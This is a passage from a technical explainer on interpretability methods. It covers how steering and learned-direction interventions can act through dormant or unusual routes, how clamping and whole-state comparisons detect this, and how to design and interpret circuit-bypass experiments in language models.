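An experimenter checking a circuit doesn't have to settle this dispute, because on either description, copying the MLP's whole state from a real sentence doesn't move the answer towards "John". The MLP therefore passes on no net signal in favour of the other name, and the learned direction gives little reason to add it to the ordinary circuit.

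### Harmless and misleading departures

Methods other than DAS also create states that no input would produce. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports such states with three common methods: patching with a difference of means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of DAS.

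A departure is harmless if nothing that matters depends on it. Moving the state in that direction may have no effect on the next layer, or the layer may respond only to a value's sign, so that an unusual size makes no difference. Grant and colleagues call a departure "pernicious" if it activates a dormant route. They add that the harm depends on the claim. The route doesn't matter if the claim is only that a vector can control the answer.

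They give an example in which ordinary difference-of-means steering activates a dormant neuron. A layer with inputs $h_1$ to $h_4$ feeds three neurons:

$$n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$

$$n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad n_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network answers A if their sum is positive and B otherwise. There are two ordinary states for each answer. Their difference of means is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, which the experimenter adds to each B state with a coefficient of 1:

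| State | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, first: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, second: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Steering changes both answers to A. In the first case, it acts entirely through $n_3$, which is 0 on every ordinary input. In the second, it acts through $n_1$, which ordinary A inputs also use. A single vector at natural scale can therefore act through a dormant neuron on one prompt and an ordinary neuron on another.

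Grant and colleagues suggest moving the steered state back to the closest mixture of ordinary A states. The answer then returns to B, which they take to confirm that the effect came from an unnatural state. But both steered states have the same closest mixture, the midpoint $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, where the network answers B. The correction therefore also removes the effect in the second case, where no dormant neuron was involved, so losing an effect this way does not prove that it used a dormant route.

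A dormant route can also have side effects that don't appear on the test prompts but do appear when the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, and an input that represents the context. Because $n_3$ is active, a context too weak to produce C on ordinary inputs can now produce it.

### Planting routes in real models

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which successful interventions used a dormant route. Liu and Chen (2026) solved this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by building dormant routes into GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after openings like "The king from Paris said that".

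Each planted unit reads one direction $u$ of the normalised input $\tilde x$ to an MLP two or four layers after the intervention:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot \tilde x - b)$$

The researchers set the threshold $b$ slightly above the highest value of $u \cdot \tilde x$ across their prompts. The unit therefore outputs exactly 0 on all of them, and the model behaves as before. An intervention that pushes $\tilde x$ past the threshold activates the unit, which can then affect the answer. To test whether a successful intervention needed the planted units, the researchers switched them off and checked whether the answer changed back. If it did, they called the intervention a wrong-mechanism success.

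They planted four types of route. The first used new units that wrote directly to the output. The second sent the signal through one existing neuron, and the third spread it over 64. The fourth spread it over 128 neurons, each of which stayed within its ordinary range, so only the combination of their values was unusual.

A simple way to look for false successes is to measure how far the altered state lies from ordinary states at the site of the intervention. Liu and Chen tested two such measures, distance to the nearest ordinary state and distance from the local pattern of ordinary states. They scored each by how often it ranked a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a randomly chosen genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. The scores on the pronoun task were between 0.21 and 0.46, and neither measure exceeded 0.62 on either task.

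Scores below 0.5 mean that the false successes were often closer to ordinary states than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that small changes were enough to activate the planted routes, while genuine successes often needed larger changes. This is partly because they designed the routes to be quite sensitive, and natural dormant routes might be harder to activate. The result still shows that a small departure from ordinary states at the site doesn't guarantee an ordinary mechanism.

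### Clamping later neurons

Liu and Chen instead propose looking at what happens after the intervention. They first record the 0.1 and 99.9 percentiles of each later MLP neuron's activation at the final token, using ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer as the altered run. They then repeat the intervention while clamping each neuron to the range between its two percentiles, which sets any value outside the range to the nearest limit.

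Let $L$ be the logit difference after the intervention, $L_{\text{clamp}}$ its value with clamping, and $L(x)$ its value on an ordinary prompt $x$. The score is

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(L)\,(L - L_{\text{clamp}})\big)}{\mathrm{median}_x\, |L(x)|}$$

HPC stands for hidden-pathway contribution. The numerator is the part of the winning answer's lead that clamping removes. Multiplying by the sign of $L$ makes the formula work for whichever answer wins, and the maximum sets the score to 0 if clamping increases the lead. The denominator is the typical lead on ordinary prompts. For example, if the intervention makes "she" lead by 4 logits, clamping reduces this to 1, and the typical lead is 3, the score is $(4 - 1)/3 = 1$.

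Clamping is gentler than freezing, because a clamped neuron can still respond as much as it does on ordinary inputs. The results below show how well it separated false successes from genuine ones, with ranges covering all four models and both tasks:

| Method | Single neurons leave their range | Only the combination is unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest ordinary state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
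| Clamping each neuron | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving activity towards ordinary combinations, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Clamping should work well in the first column because those routes involve the kind of unusual activity it removes. For the new units, whose ordinary range is just 0, clamping is almost the same as switching the route off. Liu and Chen therefore treat these results as a basic check.

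The second column is a harder test. Clamping scored 0.94 for GPT-2 on the "is" or "are" task but between 0.39 and 0.70 for the three larger models. The version in the last row first moves each later layer's activity towards combinations seen on similar ordinary prompts. This raised the scores to at least 0.73 for both Pythia models on both tasks, but on the pronoun task it reached only 0.57 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen. No method tested reliably detected every unusual combination.

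### Optimisation finds the planted routes

When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted routes, it often used them. For the three types of route that pushed single neurons out of range, the planted units supplied most of the lead in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task. On the other task, the shares ranged from 0.2% to 76%, possibly because the ordinary signal there is strong enough to reduce the benefit of using the planted route.

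They then prevented DAS from using the direction it had found in the unmodified model and the directions along which ordinary states vary most. On the pronoun task, DAS still changed the answer in 8% to 26% of examples, mostly through the planted routes. This is similar to training a steering vector while a circuit is frozen. The experimenter blocks the known route and uses the optimiser to find another, so success may show only that some other route *could* work.

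In GPT-2, the researchers largely prevented this for unrestricted DAS by adding a training penalty for unusual activity in later layers. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that relied mainly on the planted routes fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when DAS couldn't use the genuine directions, the penalty mostly reduced the number of successes. At least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on the planted routes that pushed single neurons out of range.

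### Does this happen in unmodified models?

The planted routes show what can go wrong but not how often, so Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the same models without planted routes. They flagged a success if its HPC score exceeded 1. They flagged at most 0.8% of successes for any model and task across whole-state patching, difference-of-means patching and two uses of DAS.

Clamping flagged nothing in GPT-2 or Pythia, even in the restricted searches. In Pythia-6.9B, after the researchers excluded the direction found by ordinary DAS and the single direction of greatest variation, the search succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples across three tasks. Clamping flagged none of these 2,232 successes. The ordinary signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions, so a search that avoids them can succeed without a dormant route.

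Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. After Liu and Chen excluded the one or four directions of greatest variation, clamping flagged 30% to 32% of the restricted search's successes on "is" or "are", and 12% to 14% of those on pronouns. The flagged successes all came from interventions at the final token of layer 20, and involved neurons that are active on ordinary inputs but had left their usual range, not neurons that are normally silent. Liu and Chen call these cases only candidates, because the numbers are small (49 of 154 in the largest case) and later components may have reacted to the clamping itself.

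Low rates in the other models aren't conclusive either. In the models with planted routes, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of false successes that pushed single neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that used unusual combinations. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it could miss an intervention that worked through unusual attention. In the two largest models, it skipped about half of the later layers.

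### How one direction can exceed the whole state

A learned direction can also exaggerate an effect without any separate dormant component. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how by splitting a patch into parts. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two runs' states at a site, and let $w$ be the gradient of the log odds, which shows how sensitive the answer is to each dimension of the state. For small changes, whole-state patching changes the log odds by about $w \cdot \Delta$. If $\Delta = \Delta_1 + \Delta_2$, then

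$$w \cdot \Delta = w \cdot \Delta_1 + w \cdot \Delta_2$$

One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the answer back.

Suppose a state has two numbers, the difference to be patched is $\Delta = (1, 0)$, and the effect of a change is its dot product with $w = (1, 1)$. Patching the whole state has an effect of 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ changes the state by about $(0.854, 0.354)$ and has an effect of about 1.207. The rest of the difference, about $(0.146, -0.354)$, has an effect of about $-0.207$, and the two effects add up to 1.

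The input doesn't change the second number. Patching along the diagonal direction changes it by 0.354, and patching the rest of the difference would change it back. The $-0.207$ comes only from how the experimenter divided the difference, so it should not be read as a separate mechanism that opposes the answer. If $w = (0, 1)$ instead, whole-state patching has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. The first number is then disconnected and the second dormant, as in the three-neuron network.

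When every pair of inputs has the same $w$ and $\Delta$, with an angle $\theta$ of less than 90° between them, the largest possible effect of one direction relative to the whole state is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

At 45°, this gives the 1.207 in the example. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° just before the output on tasks with two possible answers, which gives about 3.3. At that angle, a single direction could appear more than three times as effective as the whole state that contains it.

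Whether a learned direction reaches this maximum depends on its training objective. DAS is usually trained with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability of the desired answer. In 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, its direction moved the answer further than the whole state did. The median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the whole-state effect. Training DAS from the same starting directions to match the whole-state effect typically gave a result within a few percent of it, so the excess comes mostly from the objective.

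### Effects where the whole state has none

Tanyel and Ayvaz also compared learned directions with whole-state patching at sites throughout six small models. In the film review described earlier, patching one learned direction at the verb in layer 10 had 0.86 of the effect of changing the whole input, while patching the whole state there had 0.09. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change in input could reach.

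At 4,300 sites, DAS had a significant effect even though whole-state patching had no significant effect. The researchers also tried patching each site together with one other part of the sentence, in case the site mattered only in combination. Most of the DAS effects at these sites were small, with a median of 0.04 of the total effect, but a tenth were 0.43 or larger. A map of DAS effects would include all these sites, which a map of whole-state effects would omit.

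Much of the excess came from changes in attention. A learned direction can make the final token attend more strongly to the patched token, even when the natural difference between the two inputs wouldn't. Across all sites, freezing the later attention patterns removed 58% of the total excess but left 90% of the total whole-state effect. In the film review, freezing them removed almost all of the excess at the verb. Clamping only MLP neurons, as Liu and Chen did, might miss part of an effect like this.

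### What carries over to difference-of-means steering

Difference-of-means steering avoids the specific bypass in the three-neuron network. The difference between the states for $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$ is $(4, 0, 4)$. Adding it to $(1, 0, 1)$ gives $(5, 0, 5)$, and the output correctly changes to 5 through the third neuron. The vector's component along the dormant neuron is zero, so no steering coefficient can activate that neuron. By contrast, patching along a learned direction can turn a difference in one neuron into a change in another.

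The inflated effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz found also come mainly from learning the direction. They prove that if all pairs of inputs affect the answer through one shared direction, patching along the mean difference has the same first-order effect as patching the whole state. If the response is close to linear, adding the mean difference with a coefficient of 1 should also have about the same effect as patching the whole state does on average. A larger coefficient increases the effect, but the experimenter chooses the coefficient and can account for the increase.

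Steering vectors trained to produce a behaviour are more vulnerable to creating a bypass. Because the experimenter adds the vector directly, it can write to a dormant direction without a disconnected one to supply the difference. Training doesn't have to create a bypass, though, since Cheng and colleagues' two trained refusal vectors acted through nearly the same circuit as their difference-of-means vector.

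Nonlinear responses are a risk with both kinds of vector, as Grant and colleagues' example shows. A real mean difference may also have a small stray component along a dormant direction, and that component grows with the coefficient. The most direct evidence is fairly reassuring. In the unmodified models, Liu and Chen flagged at most 0.2% of successful difference-of-means interventions, at strengths of up to five times the average natural difference. But they intervened at only one token, while many steering experiments add the vector at every token. Some experiments also use far greater strengths, including the 26-fold and 77-fold function vectors that Shih and colleagues tested.

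## How should a cross-check be designed and read?

Researchers already use steering to check circuits, usually by steering the circuit's own components. If component A is supposed to activate component B, they change A and see whether B and the model's answer change as expected. Success is good evidence that these components matter but poor evidence that no others do, so looking for paths that bypass the circuit requires a different experiment.

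### Steering a circuit's own components

The best-known example is *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers trained a substitute for a model's MLP blocks that builds similar outputs from features, only a few of which are active at once. For a given prompt, they used it to draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

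Researchers then test the graph by changing features in the original model, often by multiplying their activations by −1. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to add 36 and 59, reversing the features for a last digit of 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became the one expected from 9 + 9. But reversing the features for a last digit of 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

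The test has to use the original model because the graph describes the substitute. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that such a graph explains the original only if the substitute is faithful to it. Correction terms make the substitute match the original's output exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that these terms are specific to one input. A match on one prompt therefore doesn't show that the two models would respond the same way to an intervention. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, also tests its graphs by ablation in the original model.

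Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in their graphs for 20 prompts. The effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graphs predicted. This is good evidence that most of the stronger connections are real, although the comparison ignored the sign of each effect. Predictions about distant layers were much less reliable. One layer after a push, the changes in the substitute and in the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew with each layer. If steering contradicts a prediction about a component many layers later, the cause may be an error in the substitute rather than a bypass.

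### What these tests hold fixed

A feature in these graphs can write to many later layers. Adding its contribution at each of those layers could count the same effect twice, because the change in one layer may already cause part of the change in the next. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues compute the altered MLP outputs once and hold the MLPs at those values up to a chosen end layer, so only MLPs after that layer can respond. They also freeze every attention pattern at its value in the unsteered run.

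These choices suit a test of the graph, which doesn't cover changes in attention, but they can hide a bypass. If a route depends on an MLP before the end layer, the experiment overwrites that MLP's response. If it depends on a head shifting its attention to a different token, freezing the attention patterns blocks it completely. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", where the graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended there. In the indirect-object circuit, freezing the patterns might block even the main route.

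Steering a circuit component cannot reveal a parallel route that branches off earlier, even if every component is free to respond. The push enters the model at the steered component and never reaches that route, so the result is the same whether or not the route exists. Steering can confirm two routes when both are in the graph. In a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, for example, suppressing either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features greatly affected the answer but had less effect on the other group. This test could easily have missed a third route that was not in the graph.

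Some confirmations are also nearly guaranteed. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows from fixed weights. If the graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes the answer, suppressing A is almost certain to suppress B. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the real test is whether C and the answer change too.

The researchers also usually tried several end layers and used the one with the largest effect, and they sometimes had to change a feature's activation by a large amount. One feature in a graph for completing an acronym had little effect when they multiplied its activation by −1, but a clear effect at −5. Selecting the best layer and using large changes both make the check more likely to succeed, even when the graph is only roughly right.

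*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) introduces an open-source library that uses a less restrictive method by default. It recalculates the features within the altered layers, so the result includes their responses. But repeatedly translating activations into features and back can accumulate errors. Neither method replaces an experiment that steers upstream, freezes the circuit and lets everything else respond.

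### Predictions, data and strength

Before steering, the experimenter should write down what the circuit predicts at each layer, so that the explanation can't be fitted to the result afterwards. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, freezing the name movers should remove most of the effect of a vector that imitates the repeated-name signal, if the vector is added before the name movers run. The experimenter should also state in advance how much of the effect could bypass the circuit. If the circuit's faithfulness is 0.87 and its contributions add to those of other components, about 13% of the effect could remain with the circuit frozen.

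The predictions should also be able to fail. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a study in which Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models plan rhymes in advance. They set two conditions that a feature could fail. It had to predict the rhyming word before the model wrote it, and it had to have a causal effect on that word.

Next, the experimenter builds the vector from prompts that weren't used to find the circuit and won't appear in the final test. This rules out a vector that works only because it fits the test prompts. The prompts should still differ from each other in the way the circuit is supposed to explain. If the circuit explains which name the model predicts, a vector that makes the model predict a place instead of a name may bypass the circuit without contradicting the analysis.

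Patching also misses components that behave the same way on both prompts in a pair. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) points out that these components may still behave differently from one pair to another. If a steering vector acts through one of them, the circuit has a real omission, but of something the original comparison held constant.

The first run should use a vector at natural scale, and later runs can increase its strength, perhaps to 2, 5 and 20 times that size. An effect at natural scale can't be due to an oversized vector. If an effect appears only at 20 times natural scale, it shows that the vector can control the behaviour, but it is weak evidence about how the model normally produces that behaviour.

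### With and without the circuit

The basic design has four runs at each layer, two with steering and two without, with the circuit intact in one run of each pair and frozen in the other. The two unsteered runs should be identical, because freezing holds each component at the value it would have anyway. If they differ, the code has a mistake. The two steered runs give the mediated fraction. Gautam and colleagues averaged the steering effects over 32 prompts before calculating this ratio, because the ratio for a single prompt can be enormous if its steering effect is close to zero.

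Steering through a sparse autoencoder needs another baseline. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) includes a run that converts the activations into features and back without changing any features. Comparing the steered run with this one avoids mistaking the autoencoder's errors for effects of steering.

If part of the effect remains with the circuit frozen, the experimenter should look for backups. In their work on logic gates in circuits, Chen and colleagues combine noising and denoising to distinguish three ways in which two components can contribute:

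| How the components combine | Corrupt one in a clean run | Restore one in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed (AND) | Behaviour fails | Behaviour does not return |
| Either is enough (OR) | Behaviour survives | Behaviour returns |
| Their effects add (ADDER) | Behaviour weakens | Behaviour partly returns |

The OR pattern reveals redundant components that are active on ordinary inputs. A backup that is inactive on both prompts won't appear in either test, so the experimenter also has to ablate the main components and see what becomes active. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a similar way to find important features that their graphs omit, which is to look for inactive features that a single ablation would activate.

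Freezing the suspected backups along with the circuit stops them from compensating for it, so they can't be the cause of an apparent bypass. But if a suspected backup responds to steering while the circuit is intact, freezing it also removes part of steering's normal effect. Before calling it a backup, the experimenter should therefore compare its value in the unsteered run with its value in the steered run with the circuit intact.

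The next run also clamps later neurons to their ordinary ranges. This rules out effects that need individual neurons to leave those ranges, but it tends to miss effects that depend on unusual combinations of activations. Clamping can change the output even without steering, so this run needs an unsteered baseline with the same clamps.

### Comparing the vector with other interventions

Patching the whole state at the same positions shows how far a real change of input moves the answer through that site. A steering effect of similar size at natural scale is reassuring. If the patch has little effect but the vector has a large one, the vector is probably doing something that the model doesn't do there on these inputs. The comparison gives evidence about location only at a partial cut.

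The experimenter should also test random vectors of the same length. Gautam and colleagues drew a new random direction for each prompt and scaled it to the average length of their real vectors, so the baseline did not depend on a single random vector. They also tested a direction from ordinary instruction training that did not include the training objective they were studying. This helped rule out the possibility that any fine-tuning would have produced the same internal changes.

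Random vectors alone are too easy to beat, since most random directions may have little to do with the model's normal activity. In the past-tense experiment on Qwen, the task's own vector easily beat a random one but did no better than a vector for Spanish translation. An experimenter should include vectors for unrelated behaviours as well. All the comparison vectors should also be run with the circuit frozen, because the part of the steering effect that bypasses the circuit might not be specific to the task's vector, even if the overall effect is.

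Finally, the experimenter repeats the test on held-out prompts, including new sentence templates, and then on a second model. Held-out prompts rule out a result that depends on the original wording. Testing a second model can rule out a peculiarity of the first, provided the experimenter finds the corresponding circuit there and doesn't assume that the same layers and heads have the same roles. If the second model has no bypass, the first result may still hold for the first model.

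### A reporting check for learned directions

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a shorter check for directions learned by training. It compares $e$, the effect of patching along the learned direction, with $G^*$, the effect of patching the whole state at the same site. To allow for sites that matter only in combination, $G^*$ is the larger of the effect of patching the site alone and the effect the site adds when one other part of the sentence is also patched.

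1. Measure $G^*$ and its confidence interval.
2. Report $e/G^*$. If the whole interval for this ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training selected. A larger effect is not stronger evidence about the site.
3. If $e$ is reliably above zero but $G^*$ is not, don't conclude that the model uses the site. If $e$ is also reliably larger than $G^*$, call the effect off-route.

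In every case, they also recommend repeating the intervention with attention patterns frozen. The table gives some of their results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, as shares of the effect of changing the whole input. The first four rows come from the film review described earlier, and the last from a sentence ending "and I felt very":

| Site | Learned direction, $e$ | Whole state, $G^*$ | $e/G^*$ | Share of $e$ removed by freezing attention |
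|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | – | 88% |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | – | 12% |

At "sweet" in layer 8, the learned direction does about as much as the whole state, so there is no excess to explain. The low ratio in layer 2 isn't evidence against the learned direction, because $G^*$ may include a contribution from another part of the sentence. The ratio of 8.5 at "cherished" reflects the exaggerated effect described earlier. At "very", the direction has a large effect where the whole state has almost none, and most of this effect remains when attention is frozen, so freezing attention patterns wouldn't expose every misleading result.

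The check needs at most five patched runs for each pair of prompts at a site. It can still miss an ordinary effect that depends on three or more parts of the sentence together. Tanyel and Ayvaz caution that their numbers don't apply to steering. For an added vector, a ratio above 1 could mean only that the experimenter chose a large coefficient, so the fairest comparison is at natural scale. Even a ratio of exactly 1 doesn't show which later components carried the effect. Finding that out still requires freezing the circuit.

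### Two invented results

Suppose an experimenter steers upstream of a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.87 and measures the change in the logit difference. In both frozen conditions, the experimenter also freezes every suspected backup. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Strength of the vector | Circuit intact | Circuit frozen | Circuit frozen and later neurons clamped | Mediated fraction |
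|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scale | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.40 |
| 20 times natural scale | 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.17 |

At natural scale, the mediated fraction is $(2.0 - 1.2)/2.0 = 0.40$, so 60% of the effect remains with the circuit frozen. The circuit's faithfulness would lead us to expect only about 13%, or 0.26, to remain. Clamping lowers the remaining effect only from 1.2 to 1.1, so that effect doesn't depend much on single neurons leaving their ordinary ranges. If whole-state patching also moves the answer by about 2.0, and random and unrelated vectors move it little, the circuit analysis has probably missed a parallel route.

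The experimenter should then try to find that route, because an unknown backup or an unusual combination of neurons could give the same numbers. The case for a parallel route would be much stronger if the experimenter found components outside the circuit that respond to the same difference between ordinary prompts, and freezing them removed most of the remaining 1.2.

At 20 times natural scale, the mediated fraction is $(3.6 - 3.0)/3.6 = 0.17$. This low ratio does not make the stronger vector better evidence against the circuit, because clamping reduces the remaining effect from 3.0 to 0.3, a loss of 90%. The bypass depends on unusual activity, either in a dormant route or in ordinary components pushed beyond their usual range, so it gives little reason to add anything to the circuit.

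The result at natural scale is the better guide to what the model does on ordinary inputs. At that scale, 1.1 remained after clamping, which is evidence of a parallel route. Only 0.3 remained after clamping with the larger push, but that doesn't rule out the route. A very long vector can shrink ordinary signals when the model normalises the residual stream, and clamping a badly disturbed state may disrupt the parallel route too.

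### Testing many layers

The number of runs in the full design grows quickly. Testing 26 layers at three strengths, with the circuit intact, frozen, frozen along with its backups, and frozen with clamping, takes $26 \times 3 \times 4 = 312$ steered runs per prompt. Adding 19 random vectors raises this to 6,240. The experimenter can instead scan all the layers at natural scale with only the intact and frozen conditions, which takes 52 steered runs per prompt, and then use the full design at two or three promising layers.

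Testing many layers also produces false positives. If there is no bypass anywhere and each of 26 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{26} \approx 0.74$$

Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, so testing several layers is less likely to produce a false positive than running the same number of independent tests, but the chance can still be far above 5%. Even when the effect is real, the largest measurement across layers tends to overstate it. The experimenter should choose the layer on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another.

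Random vectors should go through the same selection as the steering vector. An experimenter who reports the steering vector's largest bypass across 26 layers should compare it with each random vector's largest bypass across those layers. With 19 random vectors, an equally effective steering vector would then beat them all only 1 time in 20. Using the random vectors' results only at the layer where the steering vector did best would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

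### When nothing happens

If steering has no effect with the circuit intact, the experiment can't show whether the vector's effect would work through the circuit. The mediated fraction is meaningless because its denominator is close to zero. The next step is to patch the whole state at the same site to check whether the vector is the problem.

An effect that disappears with the circuit frozen is more informative, but the experimenter still has to consider how large a bypass could have gone undetected. Suppose steering changes the logit difference by 2.0 normally and by 0.1 with the circuit frozen, and the confidence interval for the second figure runs from −0.5 to 0.7. A bypass carrying 0.7 of the original 2.0, or 35%, would still be compatible with the result. An average near zero can also hide positive effects on some prompts and negative effects on others, so the results for individual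 prompts matter too.

The experimenter can check whether the test would detect a bypass by leaving one important component of the circuit unfrozen. Some of the steering effect should return. If it doesn't, the test may be too insensitive, or the other frozen components may block the signal before it reaches the unfrozen one. The experimenter can also freeze the same number of components outside the circuit. If this removes just as much of the effect, the original result may be due more to the number of components frozen than to the circuit itself.

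### What different results support

Each conclusion in this table assumes that the experimenter has confirmed the result on held-out prompts:

| Result | Conclusion it supports | Rival explanation left open |
|---|---|---|
| The effect at natural scale disappears with the circuit frozen | The vector acts mainly through the circuit | The vector may not reach a parallel route, or the frozen components may block almost any signal |
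| Much of the effect at natural scale survives freezing the circuit and suspected backups, and clamping later neurons | The circuit analysis missed a parallel route | An unknown backup or an unusual combination of neurons carries the effect |
| The remaining effect disappears only when suspected backups are also frozen | The model has a backup route | The same components may also carry part of the behaviour on ordinary inputs |
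| The remaining effect disappears with clamping | The bypass depends on unusual activity | Clamping may have disrupted an ordinary route |
| Freezing the circuit makes steering more effective | Some of the circuit's components oppose the effect | Freezing may have triggered a response elsewhere |
| The vector works only far above natural scale | The vector can control the behaviour | It may imitate a signal that the model normally produces in a later layer |
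| Random or unrelated vectors work equally well | The effect isn't specific to this vector | Different vectors may share a direction that the model ordinarily uses |
| The vector works, but whole-state patching at the same site doesn't | The vector's success isn't evidence that the model ordinarily uses the site | The site may matter only in combination with several others |
| Whole-state patching works, but the vector doesn't | The site carries relevant information that the vector doesn't reproduce | The vector may be too weak, or later layers may cancel it |
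| Neither works at a site where the circuit predicts an effect | The circuit may be wrong about that site | Other positions may carry the same information, or later components may compensate |
| A bypass appears at only one of many tested layers | That layer is worth testing again | The result may be a false positive |
| A bypass appears in one model but not in another | The first model may have a route that the second lacks | The two circuits may not correspond, or the second test may be too insensitive |
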